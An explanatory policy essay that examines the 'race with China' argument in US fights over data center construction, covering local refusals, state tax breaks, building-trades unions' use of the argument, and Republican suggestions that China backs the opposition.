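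Refusals are most serious for the country when there are many of them. A town that turns down a data center avoids all of the noise and gives up only a tiny part of any national benefit, so refusing can be sensible for each town even if everyone is worse off when many refuse. After the November elections, about 40 percent of planned capacity was in states that wanted a pause. If most of those states impose one, developers will run out of places to build. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Build the cloud here, or China will there*, argues that the country would then build less and "hand more of the strategic advantage to China". That is a reasonable worry about dozens of restrictions together, and about a federal moratorium, which developers could not avoid by moving to another state.

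The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is a partial answer to the race argument. It could slow Chinese companies while Americans paused, but those companies could still use the chips they already have or ones made in China.

### Why here, and why with a tax break?

Even if the country must build data centers quickly, that is no reason to prefer one town over another. Related Digital compared four sites in Michigan, and a campus on any of them would have given the United States the same computing capacity. If the national need is urgent, Congress could pay for power lines or compensate the communities that accept data centers. A council member in Hobart who votes against a data center is rejecting one site, and may have good reasons for doing so.

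The argument is even weaker as a case for state tax breaks. Virginia's research agency credited the state's exemption with attracting most of the investment that used it, but didn't conclude that this investment would otherwise have gone abroad. When Illinois and Indiana bid for the same data center, it gets built in the United States whichever state wins. A tax break helps in a race with China only if it leads to a data center that wouldn't otherwise have been built in any state, or gets one built sooner.

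National security also doesn't require union labor. Hutsell supports data centers "provided they are built by union labor". That condition would make little sense if the race were his main concern, because a non-union data center can run the same models. He could reply that trained crews finish sooner and make fewer mistakes. The need for skilled workers is probably the part of the race argument that helps unions most. BlackRock and CSIS both treat skilled labor as a limit on what the country can build. If they are right, the race is a good reason to pay for more apprenticeships and would justify grants much larger than OpenAI's.

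Booker wants limits on data center expansion despite the race with China. In the same statement where he calls data centers vital to the nation, he says that expansion "cannot come at the expense of our workers or communities".

### Suspicions about the opponents

Some Republicans go further and suggest that China is encouraging the opposition. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the Trump administration to look harder at possible ties between China and groups opposed to AI, according to a New York Post report carried by Legal Insurrection (2026), a conservative site. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting" to influence decisions on data centers. A member of the Minnesota House of Representatives was less cautious, blaming "PR wars waged by communists across the globe" while conceding that some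 local concerns were legitimate.

*China Targets US Data Centers As Unions Fight Back* (Smith, 2026), an August article for the conservative site RedState, discussed China-linked bots alongside unions' warnings to politicians about lost jobs. Such bots may well exist, but they would have to be very effective to account for November's ballot results, and the people who filled Saline's township hall had reason to worry about a project next door. The unions also accuse opponents of spreading misinformation, but the Cleveland council blames "special interest groups" and the pipefitters blame "small groups of vocal residents", rather than China.

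### What the argument does for a union

When a union officer asks a council to approve a data center, residents can discount the request as self-interest, because the work would go to the union's own members. If the country is in a race, the officer can present that work as a service to the nation. Kent Conrad, a former Democratic senator from North Dakota, made this case for the trades in *Electricians and plumbers will power the AI race* (Roll Call, 2026). He wrote that miners and construction workers, more than the coders who get the headlines, would build what American innovation depends on.

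Unions can also use the argument to talk with Republicans, who often disagree with them about labor law. In a July speech, Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, presented a plan to help the country "outcompete Communist China" and put support for American workers first among its five priorities (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2026). A building trades officer can agree with nearly all of that without discussing project labor agreements.

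It is less clear how much the unions get in return, since the administration hasn't supported everything else they want to build. On the day the White House published its AI plan, McGarvey appealed to President Trump as "a builder" in NABTU's *Blue-Collar Construction Workers and Their Families Need Your Help, Mr. President* (2025). He complained that people around the president were canceling projects and thousands of construction jobs with them. Cooper is much angrier in *We Can’t Slow Down*. He accuses Trump of killing offshore wind projects that IBEW members were building and of discarding labor standards on federally backed work.

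The argument about a race with China also hasn't kept Republicans on the industry's side. Abbott halted approvals in Texas, and Garrity called for a pause in Pennsylvania. Most voters in The Center Square's June poll weren't persuaded by the argument either, and union officers may have noticed. When Jason Parker of Virginia's building trades defended the industry to Plautz, he called it "something that's birthed right here in America". He meant having an industry to work in again, which is probably easier to explain to a neighbor than the balance of power with China.
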